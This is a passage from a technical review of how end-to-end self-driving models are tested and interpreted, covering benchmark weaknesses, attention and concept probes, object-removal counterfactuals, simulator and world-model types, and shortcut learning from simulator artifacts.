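| RealEngine with road users inserted | 53.8 | 39.2 | 28.1 |

On NAVSIM, a planner that could not observe the traffic did almost as well as one that could. Löwens and colleagues attribute this partly to the planner receiving the car's initial speed and acceleration. If the human driver had already begun to brake for a red light, the planner could keep braking without an image of the light. It also drove more slowly where traffic was usually dense, which is enough to avoid most collisions over four seconds.

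Bench2Drive starts each route with the car at rest, so the initial speed provides no information. The memory version still completed 21 of the 220 routes without an infraction, including all five in which a car merges from a slip road. The planner could pass those five by always slowing down before the merge. When new road users were inserted into RealEngine scenes, the planner did worse with memories than with no images, although that test has only 21 scenes.

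Löwens and colleagues retrained the planner to use memories, so this experiment examines the benchmarks and does not show that DrivoR with working cameras ignores traffic. To check whether the camera version had memorised the test locations, they also removed all Pittsburgh drives from its training data and tested it in Pittsburgh. Its score rose slightly, from 39.0 to 42.7, so memorised streets probably do not explain its performance.

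The result also qualifies the earlier finding that NAVSIM scores predict closed-loop driving well. A benchmark can rank camera-based planners in roughly the right order and still give a high score to one that cannot react to a pedestrian.

### Attention maps and causal filtering

Many networks contain attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the image as a weighted sum, Σ αᵢvᵢ, where vᵢ is the information from region i and αᵢ is its weight. Plotting the weights over the image gives an attention map, which shows how much of each region's information enters the sum. The bright regions are not necessarily the reasons for the model's action, because later layers may not use that information.

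In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, Kim and Canny (2017) trained a network with attention to predict steering from about 16 hours of real road logs. They then used an intervention they called causal filtering, in which they masked the highlighted regions one at a time and kept only those whose removal changed the predicted steering. Some highlighted regions had no effect. Kim and Canny call these spurious, but they are a flaw in the explanation rather than shortcuts used by the network, since a shortcut would have to influence the prediction.

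Li and colleagues' results show a similar gap between a visual explanation and an intervention. They calculated gradients, which measure how much the planned path responds to a tiny change in each input, and found that the model became more sensitive to the obstacle list when something appeared ahead. Yet setting that list to zero lowered the driving score by less than half a point. Both results can be right, because a gradient measures the response with the other inputs in place, and the model could use the bird's-eye view instead once the list was gone.

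A weakness of causal filtering is that masked patches don't occur in real road scenes. The steering may therefore change because of the patch itself rather than what it covers.

### Removing objects from real images

In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid strange patches by inpainting, using a generative image model to replace an object with a plausible background. They removed one detected object at a time from 210 nuScenes front-camera images, producing 3,062 pairs of original and edited images. They tested Alpamayo 1, an Nvidia model that processes images and language and produces a trajectory. It received a single still image, with its other cameras switched off, so it had less information than in normal driving.

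Alpamayo generates several random trajectories for each image. Panda and colleagues averaged these and measured how far the average trajectory moved when they removed an object. Removing a bus moved it by 0.66 metres on average, a truck by 0.51, a traffic light by 0.48, a person by 0.46 and a car by 0.35. Red lights moved it by 0.76 metres and green lights by 0.23, though the colour was clear for only 119 of the 531 lights.

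Some results were less sensible. The 17 fire hydrants averaged 0.54 metres, more than people did, and in one scene the most influential object was something the detector had labelled a tennis racket. These results could reflect shortcuts, but the rankings were too unstable to establish that. When Panda and colleagues repeated the test with three random seeds, only 40% of the objects in a scene's top three stayed there. With about 15 objects per scene, roughly a fifth would stay there by chance from one run to the next.

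The size of the edit is another possible explanation. The most influential object in a scene covered about 39,000 pixels on average, and the second most influential about 14,000. Large objects may matter more to driving, but removing them also means filling in more of the image. A tester could estimate the effect of editing by inpainting equally large patches of empty road or sky. Rerunning the original image with a new seed would give an estimate of the effect of randomness.

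About 49% of removals brought the model's best trajectory closer to the human driver's path. Panda and colleagues take this as a sign that the model responds to the scene as a whole, but small random changes to the trajectory would produce a similar percentage.

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) uses a model's explanation of its action to choose which object to remove from the scene. If the explanation is that the model stopped for a pedestrian, the tester edits the pedestrian out of the images and has the model produce a new explanation and path. The tester then compares the shift in the path with the shift from blanking the cameras, because some models respond more strongly than others to any change in the image. If the explanation changes but the path does not, the pedestrian was probably not what made the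 model stop, unless there was another reason to stop, such as a red light.

### Following a removed object through the layers

Panda and colleagues also compared the activations inside Alpamayo for the original and edited images. They used one minus the cosine similarity, which is zero when two sets of activations point in the same direction, grows as they diverge, and cannot be negative. In the part of the model that processes images, the published differences are negative and around one ten-millionth in size. These values are more likely to be rounding errors, and they give no reliable information about that part of the model. Panda and colleagues instead interpret the negative sign as evidence that the edited region is more consistent than the original.

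In the language part, the differences stayed flat until about layer 15 of 36. They then grew to about 0.06 for buses and 0.02 for trucks, but stayed near zero for cars. The language part passes its result to a separate network that generates the trajectory. Panda and colleagues split the removals at the median in two ways, by how much this result changed and by how much the trajectory's accuracy changed.

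| | Accuracy changed more than the median | Accuracy changed less |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Handover changed more than the median | 33% | 17% |
| Handover changed less | 17% | 33% |

If changes at the handover and changes in accuracy were unrelated, each cell would contain 25% of cases, so a change at the handover only loosely predicts a change in accuracy. Panda and colleagues suggest that in the 17% of cases where only the accuracy changed much, the object's influence bypassed the handover point they measured. Random variation between trajectories could also account for some of these cases.

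### Readable concepts and used concepts

A concept classifier is a small model that looks for a particular idea, such as "pedestrian ahead", in a network's activations. The tester collects activations h from scenes with and without pedestrians and trains the classifier to tell them apart, often with a formula as simple as

probability of a pedestrian = σ(w · h + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training sets w and b. If the classifier works on new scenes, the activations contain information about pedestrians.

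The planner may not use that information. Suppose h consists of two numbers, one that is high when a pedestrian is present and another that is high when the gap to the car ahead is closing. If the planner brakes according to the second number alone, the classifier can detect every pedestrian even though their presence never causes the car to brake. TransFuser had a fault of this kind. In one of Jaeger and colleagues' examples, the model's own map of the road was quite accurate, but its planned path stopped following the road and headed for the target point.

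*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) applied sparse autoencoders to a single-camera planner. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses activations as a long list of features, few of which are active at once, in the hope that people can recognise what each one stands for. A small add-on network trained on these features reduced errors in choosing a trajectory by 3.44%, more than a similar add-on without them. The features therefore contain useful information, but because the improvement came from a new network, it does not show that the original planner used that information. Simpler tools have the same limit.

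To test whether a model uses the information in an activation, the tester has to change the activation. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) does this by activation patching, which sets one feature to its average value over the data set and measures how the output changes. Patching every feature would take too much computing, so the method first uses gradients to pick likely candidates and patches only those. In the two-number example, patching the pedestrian number would leave the braking unchanged, which would show that the planner does not use it.

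### Concepts on a real car

Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, built CW-Net, a planner that has to use concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" to choose a trajectory. The planner it was based on proposed several trajectories, scored each one and chose the best. CW-Net replaced the final scoring layer with a concept classifier and a new layer that calculates the score only from the classifier's output. The replacement changed driving results in closed-loop simulation by less than 1%.

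The researchers then tested CW-Net on a real car on a closed course and a private lot. At one spot, the car repeatedly stopped beside a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the cause. But CW-Net's probability for the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before each stop, although no vehicle was there. When the researchers removed the cone, the car stopped in the same place with nearly the same pattern of speed and concept probability, so the cone was not needed for the stop.

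The cause of the concept's activation is unknown. The concept's name may also be misleading, because the classifier had an average precision of 23%, meaning that most of its detections were false. CW-Net guarantees that the planner uses its concepts, so the planner certainly used the number labelled "approaching stopped vehicle". But CW-Net does not guarantee that the labels are accurate, and that number may also have responded to several other things.

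In another case, the car got stuck near a pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the cause, but CW-Net gave a high probability to "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car further from the parked vehicles, the probability fell and the car set off. This is weaker evidence than the cone test, because moving the car also changed its position and its view of everything else.

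In a third test, which involved a cyclist, the car stopped safely every time, yet the probability of "close to cyclist" never reached 1%. Kenny and colleagues later found that the planner lacked suitable inputs for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit this one. The car's separate, rule-based safety system had overridden the planner and stopped the car.

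## Types of renderer, and what each lets a tester control

Kenny and colleagues could check whether a traffic cone was stopping their car by removing the cone. A tester can't lower the sun over a real street or remove a building, but can do both in a simulator. How well the simulator makes such a change without altering the rest of the scene depends on how it produces its images.

A simulated test has high causal clarity if it meets three conditions:

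1. The tester can set the variable alone.
2. The tester knows the value that the variable took in the finished scene, which may differ from the value requested.
3. Nothing else changes unnoticed.

Other things may change as long as the tester knows about them. For example, lowering the sun lengthens every shadow, so the tester can report the joint effect of low sun and long shadows.

### State without camera images

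The simplest simulators take the positions and speeds of road users, the lanes and the signals as input, and output the same information as a list of numbers or a top-down drawing, not a camera image. A tester can set each of these variables independently, and the scene state also provides perfect labels. Without camera images to render, these simulators need little computation, but they can test only planners.

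Even here, other road users can spoil a test. If the car under test brakes, the car behind it should brake too, and some simulators control that second car with a neural network trained on recorded traffic. Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Simulation*, examined whether such networks still produce sensible behaviour when they don't control one of the vehicles. They first let each network move every road user in 4,393 recorded scenes. They then repeated the scenes, but made the car that had recorded each one follow its real path.

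In one scene, the replayed car stopped when the light turned yellow, and the simulated car behind drove into it. When the network controlled both cars, the one in front drove on through the junction.

Schofield and colleagues scored how closely the traffic matched the recordings on measures including speed, spacing and collisions. They counted the simulation as confused if the replay lowered this realism score, calculated either with or without the replayed car, by more than 0.05.

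| Traffic network | Realism with full control | Scenes with confused traffic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TrafficBots V1.5 | 0.662 | 16.7% |
| GUMP | 0.702 | 35.6% |
| SMART | 0.746 | 0.6% |
| TrafficBots with control dropout | 0.655 | 7.2% |

GUMP had a better realism score than TrafficBots but twice the confusion rate, so the usual realism score is a poor guide to this problem. Schofield and colleagues attribute SMART's result to its open-loop training. Their remedy, control dropout, gives each road user a 10% chance of following its recorded path during training, so the network is trained alongside road users it cannot control. The original TrafficBots' confusion rate rose to 24.8% when the score also covered every road user that had influenced the recorded car, the group that matters most to a tester.

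Some of these failures may come from the replay, because a replayed car can't avoid simulated traffic that has departed from the recording. But the simulator doesn't control a car driven by the model under test either, so if the simulated car behind it fails to brake, the test may count a collision against a model that was right to stop.

### Plain 3D graphics

A plain 3D renderer takes shapes, colours and a camera position. It projects each surface onto the image, finds the nearest surface at each pixel and fills the pixel with that surface's colour. An object's height in pixels is f × H / Z, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels, H is the object's height and Z is its distance. With f = 1,000, a pedestrian 1.8 metres tall and 30 metres away is 60 pixels high. MetaDrive, an open-source simulator with simple graphics, can make such images.

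The tester can set the shape, position and colour of one object without changing the others. If the renderer does not calculate reflected light, painting a van red changes only the van's pixels. The projection also gives the exact distance and class of every pixel, and it runs on modest hardware. The tester cannot vary anything the renderer leaves out, so a scene without reflections can't show whether reflections mislead the model. Whether plain images also make causes easier to identify is an empirical question.

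### Game engines

A game engine such as CARLA starts from the same kind of 3D scene and adds surface materials, shadows, reflections, weather and camera effects. It can still meet all three conditions.

Suppose a tester repaints a van from white to red. The paint is a single variable in the scene state, so the tester can set it alone and knows its value. To look for side effects, the tester renders both scenes with the same traffic and exposure, subtracts one image from the other, and uses CARLA's pixel labels to find differences outside the van. On a dry road, these should be very small. On a wet road, the van's reflection also turns red, as it would on a real street.

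More realism therefore doesn't have to mean less control. Adding detail to the renderer creates more variables to hold fixed, such as the roughness of the road surface, but each is a named parameter with a value the tester can set. The drawback is partly the extra work of setting them. *DecoupleGS* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing simulators trade visual fidelity against interactivity and speed, but these are different from the ability to change one thing at a time.

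Changing a setting in a game engine can have side effects. When the sun drops below the horizon in CARLA, the street lamps come on automatically, but the cars' lights stay off until the tester turns them on. A tester who overlooks this could end up comparing daylight with a night in which every car drives unlit. Both behaviours are documented, so the tester can correct them. CARLA's weather presets also change several variables at once, so a tester who wants only a wet road needs to set the parameters individually.

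CARLA runs in real time on a suitable graphics card and, like a plain renderer, provides exact labels. Building the scenes takes more work than running them. *GSAVS* (Wilson, 2024) notes that assembling a virtual copy of a real place from a library of objects is cumbersome. *REAP* (2026), which trains a parking system, credits CARLA with robust vehicle dynamics and a broad range of scenarios but reports that the simulator's hand-made objects look noticeably different from real ones.

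### Neural reconstruction

Neural reconstruction avoids modelling a street by hand. Recorded images and camera positions go in, often with lidar data, and training produces a 3D scene that the simulator can render from new viewpoints. In Gaussian splatting, the scene consists of a huge number of soft, coloured blobs. Training adjusts their positions, sizes, colours and opacities until the rendered images match the recording. The renderer blends the blobs along each line of sight, starting with the nearest:

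pixel colour = c₁α₁ + c₂α₂(1 − α₁) + c₃α₃(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) + …

where c is a blob's colour and α its opacity. If the nearest blob has a brightness of 200 and an opacity of 0.6, and a solid blob behind it has a brightness of 50, the pixel's brightness is 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 50, or 140.

The colours include the light at the time of recording, so a white wall in shadow becomes grey. Moving the sun would require separating each surface's own colour from the light, which the basic method does not do. A tester can add or move a car much more easily if its blobs are separate from the street's.

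SceneCrafter, a simulator presented in *Unraveling the Effects of Synthetic Data on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reconstructs the static street from the five cameras in Waymo's public data set and adds cars from a separate library. For each virtual car, the team rendered 450 images at distances of 4, 10 and 15 metres and trained a set of blobs on them. They first removed reflections so that its surface would look the same from every direction, which means a tester can't use these cars to study sunlight glinting off bodywork.

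The added cars also need to match the ground and lighting of the scene. SceneCrafter estimates the height of the ground from lidar so that cars don't sink into a slope or float above it. It infers the direction of the light from the point where brightness changes most sharply in a recorded image, and picks a shadow from a set prepared in advance for different directions. The inferred direction is a rough guess, since the sharpest change might be at a roofline, so a tester who knows exactly where the car is still can't be sure that its shadow matches the real ones.

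Ge and colleagues measured how rendering affects a driving model's perception. They tested VAD, an end-to-end model trained on other real scenes, on real images from 60 scenes and then on rendered versions with cars in the same labelled positions. Higher scores mean better perception.

| Images | Car detection | Lane mapping, strictest setting | Lane mapping, loosest setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
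| Real | 44.1 | 24.5 | 64.4 |
| Rendered, with virtual cars and no added shadows | 38.4 | 22.7 | 63.3 |
| Rendered, with cars scanned from real ones and added shadows | 39.6 | 21.2 | 62.2 |

Car detection fell by 4.5 to 5.7 points, which Ge and colleagues call minor and attribute mainly to false detections. Because of this decline, a tester should render both images in a matched pair. Comparing a real image with a rendered one that has an extra car would mix up the effect of the car with that of the renderer.

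They also take the higher detection score in the last row as evidence that the scanned cars and shadows are realistic. But the two rendered versions differ in both cars and shadows, so the comparison can't show which helped. Lane mapping was slightly worse with the scanned cars and shadows.

Rendering speed matters in closed-loop testing. On one high-end graphics card, SceneCrafter rendered 11.6 frames per second, each made up of six large images. NeuroNCAP, which uses an older and slower reconstruction method, rendered 1.3. DriveArena, which generates its images by diffusion, rendered only 0.2, even though its frames had a sixteenth as many pixels. *Real2Sim* (2026), another Gaussian-splatting simulator that keeps moving objects separate from the background, reports about 29 frames per second on two recordings. Each new street also needs its own training run.

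The main restriction is on viewpoint, because the image deteriorates when the car leaves its recorded path and sees surfaces that the original cameras never recorded. To keep image quality consistent when generating training data, Ge and colleagues kept the car on that path and changed only its speed. In closed loop, a model that swerves gets worse images than one that stays in its lane, so the tester may mistake a reaction to poor images for a reaction to the traffic. Pseudo-simulation, which renders a limited set of nearby views in advance, is one way to reduce this problem.

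The labels for added cars give their exact positions, while the labels for the street come from the original annotations and maps. SceneCrafter did not yet include pedestrians or cyclists. Wilson's simulator places Gaussian-splat objects inside a conventional 3D engine, which makes the objects easier to rearrange.

### Generative world models

A generative world model predicts the next images from past images, the car's actions and other conditions, without a hand-built 3D scene. comma.ai, the company behind OpenPilot, trains driving models with a version that compresses each image into a shorter list of numbers, predicts the next list and decodes it into an image. It predicts by diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps, so the same inputs can produce different videos. *Learning a Driving Simulator* (Santana and Hotz, 2016), also from comma.ai, describes an early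 model that learned to produce road video without a graphics engine, but leaves control of the simulated world for future work.

Control has improved a great deal since then. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) announced its World Model, which it adapted from Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind. It produces lidar data as well as camera images, and offers three forms of control:

- **Driving actions** change what the car does, for example to find out whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding.
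- **Scene layout** sets the roads, the traffic signals and the behaviour of other road users.
- **Language** changes the weather or the time of day, or creates a whole scene, such as an encounter with an elephant.

Waymo claims that the model's images stay realistic on routes far from the recorded one, where Gaussian splatting breaks down. It supported this with videos, but the announcement contained no benchmark results or independent evaluations, according to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*. The passage on closed-loop simulation in Waymo's August 2026 post contained no accuracy figures either.

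### What else changes when a tester asks for evening

In a game engine, the tester can lower the sun without changing the traffic. A world model learns "evening" from videos of real evenings, which also tend to have heavier traffic, lit headlamps and perhaps damper roads. Unless something else fixes these features, the model samples from P(scene | evening), the distribution a tester would observe in a road log. A causal test needs do(evening), meaning that the tester sets the evening light directly.

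The driving model in the earlier example fails in 2% of pedestrian encounters in heavy traffic and 1% in light traffic, regardless of lighting. If 30% of generated daytime scenes and 70% of generated evening scenes have heavy traffic, the failure rate will be 1.3% by day and 1.7% in the evening. The simulator has reproduced the confounding between traffic and lighting that the tester wanted to remove.

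A tester can reduce the problem by fixing the layout, including every vehicle, and changing only the text. But details the layout doesn't specify, such as how wet the road is or what people wear, may still change, and the generated image may not match the layout.

Several groups have measured such side effects:

- **Lanes.** *LangDriveCTRL* (2025) ran a lane detector on edited videos and compared the results with lanes projected from the map. Its own diffusion step slightly altered the lanes, though less than the methods it was compared with. It also found that Cosmos, Nvidia's world model, changed the original background.
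- **Road markings.** *HorizonComposer* (2026) scores separately whether lanes and cars survive an edit. One of the methods it compared could not preserve left-turn markings, and losing those could change which manoeuvre is legal.
- **Internal state.** *Disentangling Visual Dynamics for World Model Planning* (2026) looked at the part of a world model that should represent only the outside world. In both driving environments, changes to the car's own behaviour affected this part more, on average, than changes to the outside world did. That was still true after extra training to separate the two, although the same training worked well for one model in a simple grid world.

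*WorldLens* (2026), a benchmark that scores world models on 24 dimensions, likewise finds that they can produce realistic images but often fail on geometry, physics and behaviour. Its supplement reports a test of five driving models in which an image classifier's average confidence in the generated vehicles was between 24% and 34%. These figures are more useful for comparing the models than for judging any one of them, because confidence doesn't measure the share of vehicles generated correctly.

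Detectors make mistakes too, and they may make more in the dark. If a lane detector finds fewer markings after an image is edited from day to evening, the edit may have removed some, or the detector may have missed them. Comparing the detector's error rates on real day and evening images would help separate the two explanations.

Some editing systems reject faulty images automatically. For edits to single objects, *HorizonWeaver* (2026) uses a vision-language model to check which way an edited vehicle is facing and whether a removed object is gone. A removal must also pass a separate check on the edges in the image. For traffic lights, the system allows only changes of colour. *AutoWeather4D* (2026) makes faults less likely by estimating the scene's geometry first, then applying new light and weather to it. It uses depth to separate the sky from the street, which prevents it from relighting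 the sky by accident.

When a tester changes the car's action in a driving world model, other events may change too. Suppose a pedestrian stepped out in the recording, and the tester asks what would have happened if the car had not slowed down. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) points out that current models receive only the events before the decision, so they generate a plausible future for the new action, in which the pedestrian may never step out. A conventional simulator can rerun the same world with the new action, and the paper uses one to produce the correct answers for its benchmark.

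*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proposes a correction that uses the recorded outcome:

new outcome ≈ recorded outcome + (prediction for new action − prediction for old action)

Suppose a car steered straight but a gust of wind pushed it 0.3 metres to the left. The model predicts a position of 0 for steering straight and 1 metre to the left for a slight turn. The corrected prediction for the turn is 0.3 + (1 − 0), or 1.3 metres to the left, because the same gust would still have been blowing. This works over short time steps, when the effect of the turn hardly depends on the gust.

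Dangerous manoeuvres are harder still. Recordings contain so few of them that a world model trained on ordinary driving alone has little basis for predicting what follows a violent swerve. *ReSim* (2025) describes collecting a varied set of such manoeuvres on real roads as infeasible, and supplements ordinary driving with other kinds of data.

### Models that exploit a simulator's flaws

A driving model trained in a simulator can learn to rely on flaws in the simulated images. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes two simulators that comma.ai built from real recordings. The company found this problem in the older simulator.

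That simulator uses reprojection, which estimates the distance of every pixel in a recorded image, works out where each point would appear from a slightly different position, and fills in the gaps. If the simulator moves the view half a metre to the left, the network should learn to steer back to the right. But the move also leaves smears around nearby objects that vary with the direction and size of the shift. The network can learn to steer using the smears without finding the lane. It will then do well in the simulator but fail to correct itself on a real road, where there are no smears.

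A companion post, also titled *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, calls this "cheating or shortcut learning". To keep the flaws small, comma.ai usually kept shifts under 4 metres. Nothing else in the simulated scene reacted, and the simulator handled reflections and night scenes badly.

Goff and colleagues also limited how much information the driving model could take from the images, to roughly 700 bits. One way to impose such a limit is to add noise to the numbers that pass from the image-processing part of a network to the planning part. If n numbers have a signal-to-noise ratio of S, they can carry at most

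C = (n/2) × log₂(1 + S) bits

With 500 numbers and a signal six times as strong as the noise, C is about 700 bits. A colour image of 512 by 256 pixels takes about 3 million bits, so the network has to discard nearly all the detail, including most faint traces of the simulator.

The limit can't guarantee that the shortcut disappears. A shift of up to 4 metres in either direction, to the nearest 10 centimetres, has 81 possible values, so encoding it takes less than 7 bits. A network trained only on simulated images could easily fit that within the limit. The limit should work better if the image-processing part is trained on real images, because these contain no smears for it to learn to encode.

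The newer simulator is a world model, and comma.ai has used it to train a version of OpenPilot that it released to drivers. During training, the world model receives a future state as well as past ones, which helps it generate a path back after the car has drifted. In the company's examples, the generated images fit that future state; for instance, a traffic light turns green. A tester who set the car's future position could therefore change the light unintentionally. The world model also did not fully render the requested sideways shifts, so a tester would need to measure the shift in the generated image before relating it to the driving model's steering.

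Testing in a different simulator is a good check for this kind of shortcut. Goff and colleagues tested their driving models in MetaDrive, whose images don't contain the flaws of the training simulators. Ge and colleagues trained VAD further on SceneCrafter images and then tested it in SceneCrafter, on streets not used in that training. The share of scenes it completed without hitting a vehicle or running out of time rose from 42% to 53%. Some of that gain could come from adaptation to the simulator's images.

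### The five types compared

| Type and example | What the tester can set alone | What else may change | Free labels | Running cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State only (SUMO) | Positions, speeds, signals | Reactions of other traffic | Everything in the scene | Very low |
| Plain 3D (MetaDrive) | The same, plus shapes, colours and camera | Little else in the image | Exact position, distance and class | Low |
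| Game engine (CARLA) | The same, plus light, weather and materials | Reflections, exposure, automatic lamps | Exact position, distance and class | Real time on a suitable graphics card |
| Reconstruction (SceneCrafter) | Added cars, and the camera near the recorded route | Image quality away from the route, mismatched shadows | Exact for added cars, otherwise from the recording | About 12 frames per second, plus training for each street |
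| World model (Waymo's World Model) | Actions, layout and text, though the image may not follow them exactly | Anything the request leaves open | Only the request itself | High: five seconds per frame for DriveArena |

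## Whether simplified graphics make causes easier to identify

A plain renderer leaves out textures, reflections and most effects of light, so a tester has fewer things to hold fixed. This could make it easier to attribute a change in a model's output to one change in the scene, but it could also change how the model behaves. Whether the benefit outweighs the drawback depends on how the tester uses the simplified images. Discussions often fail to distinguish between three uses.

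| Use of simplified images | Model trained on | Model tested on | What the result can show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training with them | Simplified images | Usually real images | Whether a model needs realistic images to learn the task |
| Probing a model that learned from them | Simplified images | Simplified images | What that model relies on |
| Probing a model that learned from real images | Real images | Simplified images | What that model relies on, if it treats both kinds of image alike |

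The last use matters most for models trained on road recordings, and it has the least direct evidence. Success in training with simplified images doesn't show that this use works, because a network trained on cartoons may work on photographs even if one trained on photographs fails on cartoons.

### Why fewer variables could help

Suppose that repainting a grey van red raises a model's brake command by 0.05 on average. The number of matched pairs a tester needs to detect this is

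n = (2.8 × s / δ)²

where δ is the average effect and s is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a test at the 5% level, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If s is 0.3, the tester needs about 282 pairs. If s is 0.1, about 32 are enough.

Simplified graphics could reduce s by making surroundings more alike, since the same change can have different effects in different surroundings. For example, a red van stands out against a grey wall but not in front of a row of red shops. Its effect should vary less in a world of flat colours with no shops. A plain scene also makes the cause easier to identify because there is no red reflection on a wet road to rule out.

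The advantage disappears if simplification also weakens the effect. If plain graphics cut s from 0.3 to 0.1 but shrink the effect from 0.05 to 0.015, the tester needs about 348 pairs, more than before. This could happen if the model responds mainly to highlights on the red paint, which the plain renderer does not draw.

### Keeping the street the same instead

A tester can get much of the same gain without giving up realism. The variance of the differences has two parts:

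s² = variance from the surroundings + all other variance

When s is 0.3, the total variance is 0.09. Suppose 0.08 of that comes from differences in the surroundings. If the tester runs every pair on one street in CARLA, that part disappears and s falls to 0.1. The tester then needs only 32 pairs to detect an effect of 0.05 on that street, the same number as in the plain world.

The result applies only to that street, but a result from plain graphics is similarly limited to a world without real surroundings. In the realistic engine, the tester can repeat the 32 pairs on other streets. Testing nine streets would take 288 pairs, about as many as the original test, and would show where the effect is strong, weak or reversed.

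Repeated pairs on nine streets are better for understanding a shortcut, but they would give a poor estimate of how much it matters on average across all streets. The standard error would be about 0.09, compared with 0.018 for 282 pairs that each use a different street.

Even on one street, the change itself has side effects, such as the red reflection. A game engine lets the tester switch many of these off separately. If the effect of the van shrinks when the tester switches off only the reflections, the tester knows the reflections contributed to it. Switching to flat colours removes reflections, textures and shadows together, so the tester cannot tell which of them mattered.

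### A model that brakes for long shadows

Suppose a model trained on real images gives a brake command of 0.05 on an empty road, and a long shadow across the lane raises it by 0.30. A tester wants to know whether low sun affects the model, but uses a simulator that draws no shadows and renders the same image wherever the sun is. In that simulator, the true difference in braking between high and low sun is zero.

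If the output still varies from run to run and the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.1, then 32 pairs give a 95% margin of error of about 0.035. The tester would confidently but wrongly rule out an effect of 0.30. Running 282 pairs would reduce the margin to 0.012 and make the wrong conclusion look even more certain.

The measurement is correct for a world without shadows, but it is a mistake to apply it to real roads, where low sun casts long shadows. Without shadows, the LanEvil++ tests would have missed one of the most harmful features they found.

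Missing shadows can also distort findings that aren't about shadows. Suppose a model recognises pedestrians partly by the shadow at their feet, and brakes at 0.60 when the shadow is present and 0.40 when it is missing. In the plain simulator, the tester would measure 0.40 and might conclude that the model responds too weakly to pedestrians in general.

A plain scene becomes useful once the tester suspects that shadows are making the model brake. The tester can paint a dark strip across the road and compare the model's braking with and without it. The strip changes only part of the road surface, whereas lowering the sun to lengthen a shadow in a realistic engine also changes the direction of the light and may cause glare.

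If a driving model brakes for a plain dark strip on a simulated road, a dark shape is enough to make it brake in that scene. If it doesn't brake, the result is less informative, because real shadows have softer edges and leave the road's texture visible, so they could still affect the model. Testers can use this method only for cues they have already thought of.

### How models respond to unfamiliar images

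A model trained on real images may handle plain images poorly or interpret them using different cues. In *What Makes Good Synthetic Training Data for Learning Disparity and Optical Flow*, Mayer and colleagues (2018) ran an experiment that helps separate unfamiliarity from difficulty. Their networks estimated optical flow, which is how far each point moves between two images. They rendered the same scenes of flying chairs without shading, with fixed shading on each surface, and with a lamp that produced realistic shadows and highlights.

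They trained a network on each version and tested it on all three and on Sintel, a set of scenes from an animated film with realistic lighting. The numbers are average errors in pixels.

| Training images | No shading | Fixed shading | Realistic lighting | Sintel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No shading | 2.71 | 2.77 | 2.93 | 4.41 |
| Fixed shading | 2.69 | 2.67 | 2.79 | 4.16 |
| Realistic lighting | 2.94 | 2.85 | 2.74 | 4.22 |

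The network trained with realistic lighting had an error of 2.74 on images with that lighting and 2.94 on unshaded images, an increase of 7%. The unshaded images weren't harder in themselves, because the network trained on them had an error of only 2.71, so the increase probably came from unfamiliarity. The comparison changes only realism and resembles probing a real-image model with plain images, but its training images were also synthetic, and it measured accuracy without testing which cues each network used.

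Training with realistic lighting gave little advantage on Sintel, and fixed shading did slightly better. Mayer and colleagues conclude that "realism is overrated" for learning basic optical flow, but warn that this may not hold for tasks such as object recognition. Their warning applies to driving models, which have to recognise pedestrians and signs as well as motion. Some kinds of realism did help. Adding the colour errors of a typical camera sensor to the training images improved a related network's score on real street images by 5%.

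In *Driving Policy Transfer via Modularity and Abstraction*, Müller, Koltun and colleagues (2018) report a more encouraging result for real-image models. They trained networks to mark which parts of an image were road, then tested them on CARLA images and 36 real photographs. They scored the networks on how well the marked regions overlapped with the correct ones, with 100 for a perfect match.

| Training images | Score on CARLA images | Score on real photographs |
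| --- | --- | --- |
| CARLA images | 97.5 | 56.7 |
| 70 local photographs | 70.1 | 77.4 |
| Cityscapes, a large set of street photographs | 92.2 | 87.4 |

The Cityscapes network worked well on simulated images that were not in its training data, while the network trained on 70 photographs did much worse. A model with broad training may therefore be easier to probe in simulation. But CARLA's images have textures and shadows, so the result does not extend to flat colours. Finding the road is also simpler than choosing how to drive, and similar scores can come from different cues.

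*Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) compared rendered scenes of a car's interior with real ones. The researchers recreated 53 scenes in a real vehicle, using three people, a baby doll and objects such as a drink can. They report high agreement between the models' results on the rendered and real images. Because the renderings were meant to resemble reality, this is stronger evidence for careful rendering than for simplified graphics.

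The practitioners Song and colleagues interviewed considered some simulators adequate for testing planning or control but unsuitable for testing perception, where materials and reflections matter.

### Shortcuts that simple scenes create

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks to locate geometric objects on a table using only unrealistic simulated images. Domain randomisation means randomly varying features that should not matter. For each training image, the simulator gave surfaces random colours, gradients or check patterns, and varied the lights, the camera and the other objects on the table. On 480 real webcam images, the networks' average error in locating objects was about 1.5 centimetres.

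This is strong evidence that a network can learn a visual task without realistic images, at least on a table-top. But the images were far from simple, because domain randomisation adds variation rather than removing it. With 10,000 training images, accuracy fell sharply when the simulator used fewer than 1,000 different sets of textures. Because an object's colour changed at random, it carried no information about the object's position that the network could learn to use, and factorial tests rely on the same principle.

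Another comparison by Tobin and colleagues shows how a simple scene can create a shortcut. They trained some networks on scenes with only the target object on the table. The results table gives the average error on real images in centimetres.

| Training scenes | Target alone | With other objects | Target partly hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With other objects | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Target only | 1.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

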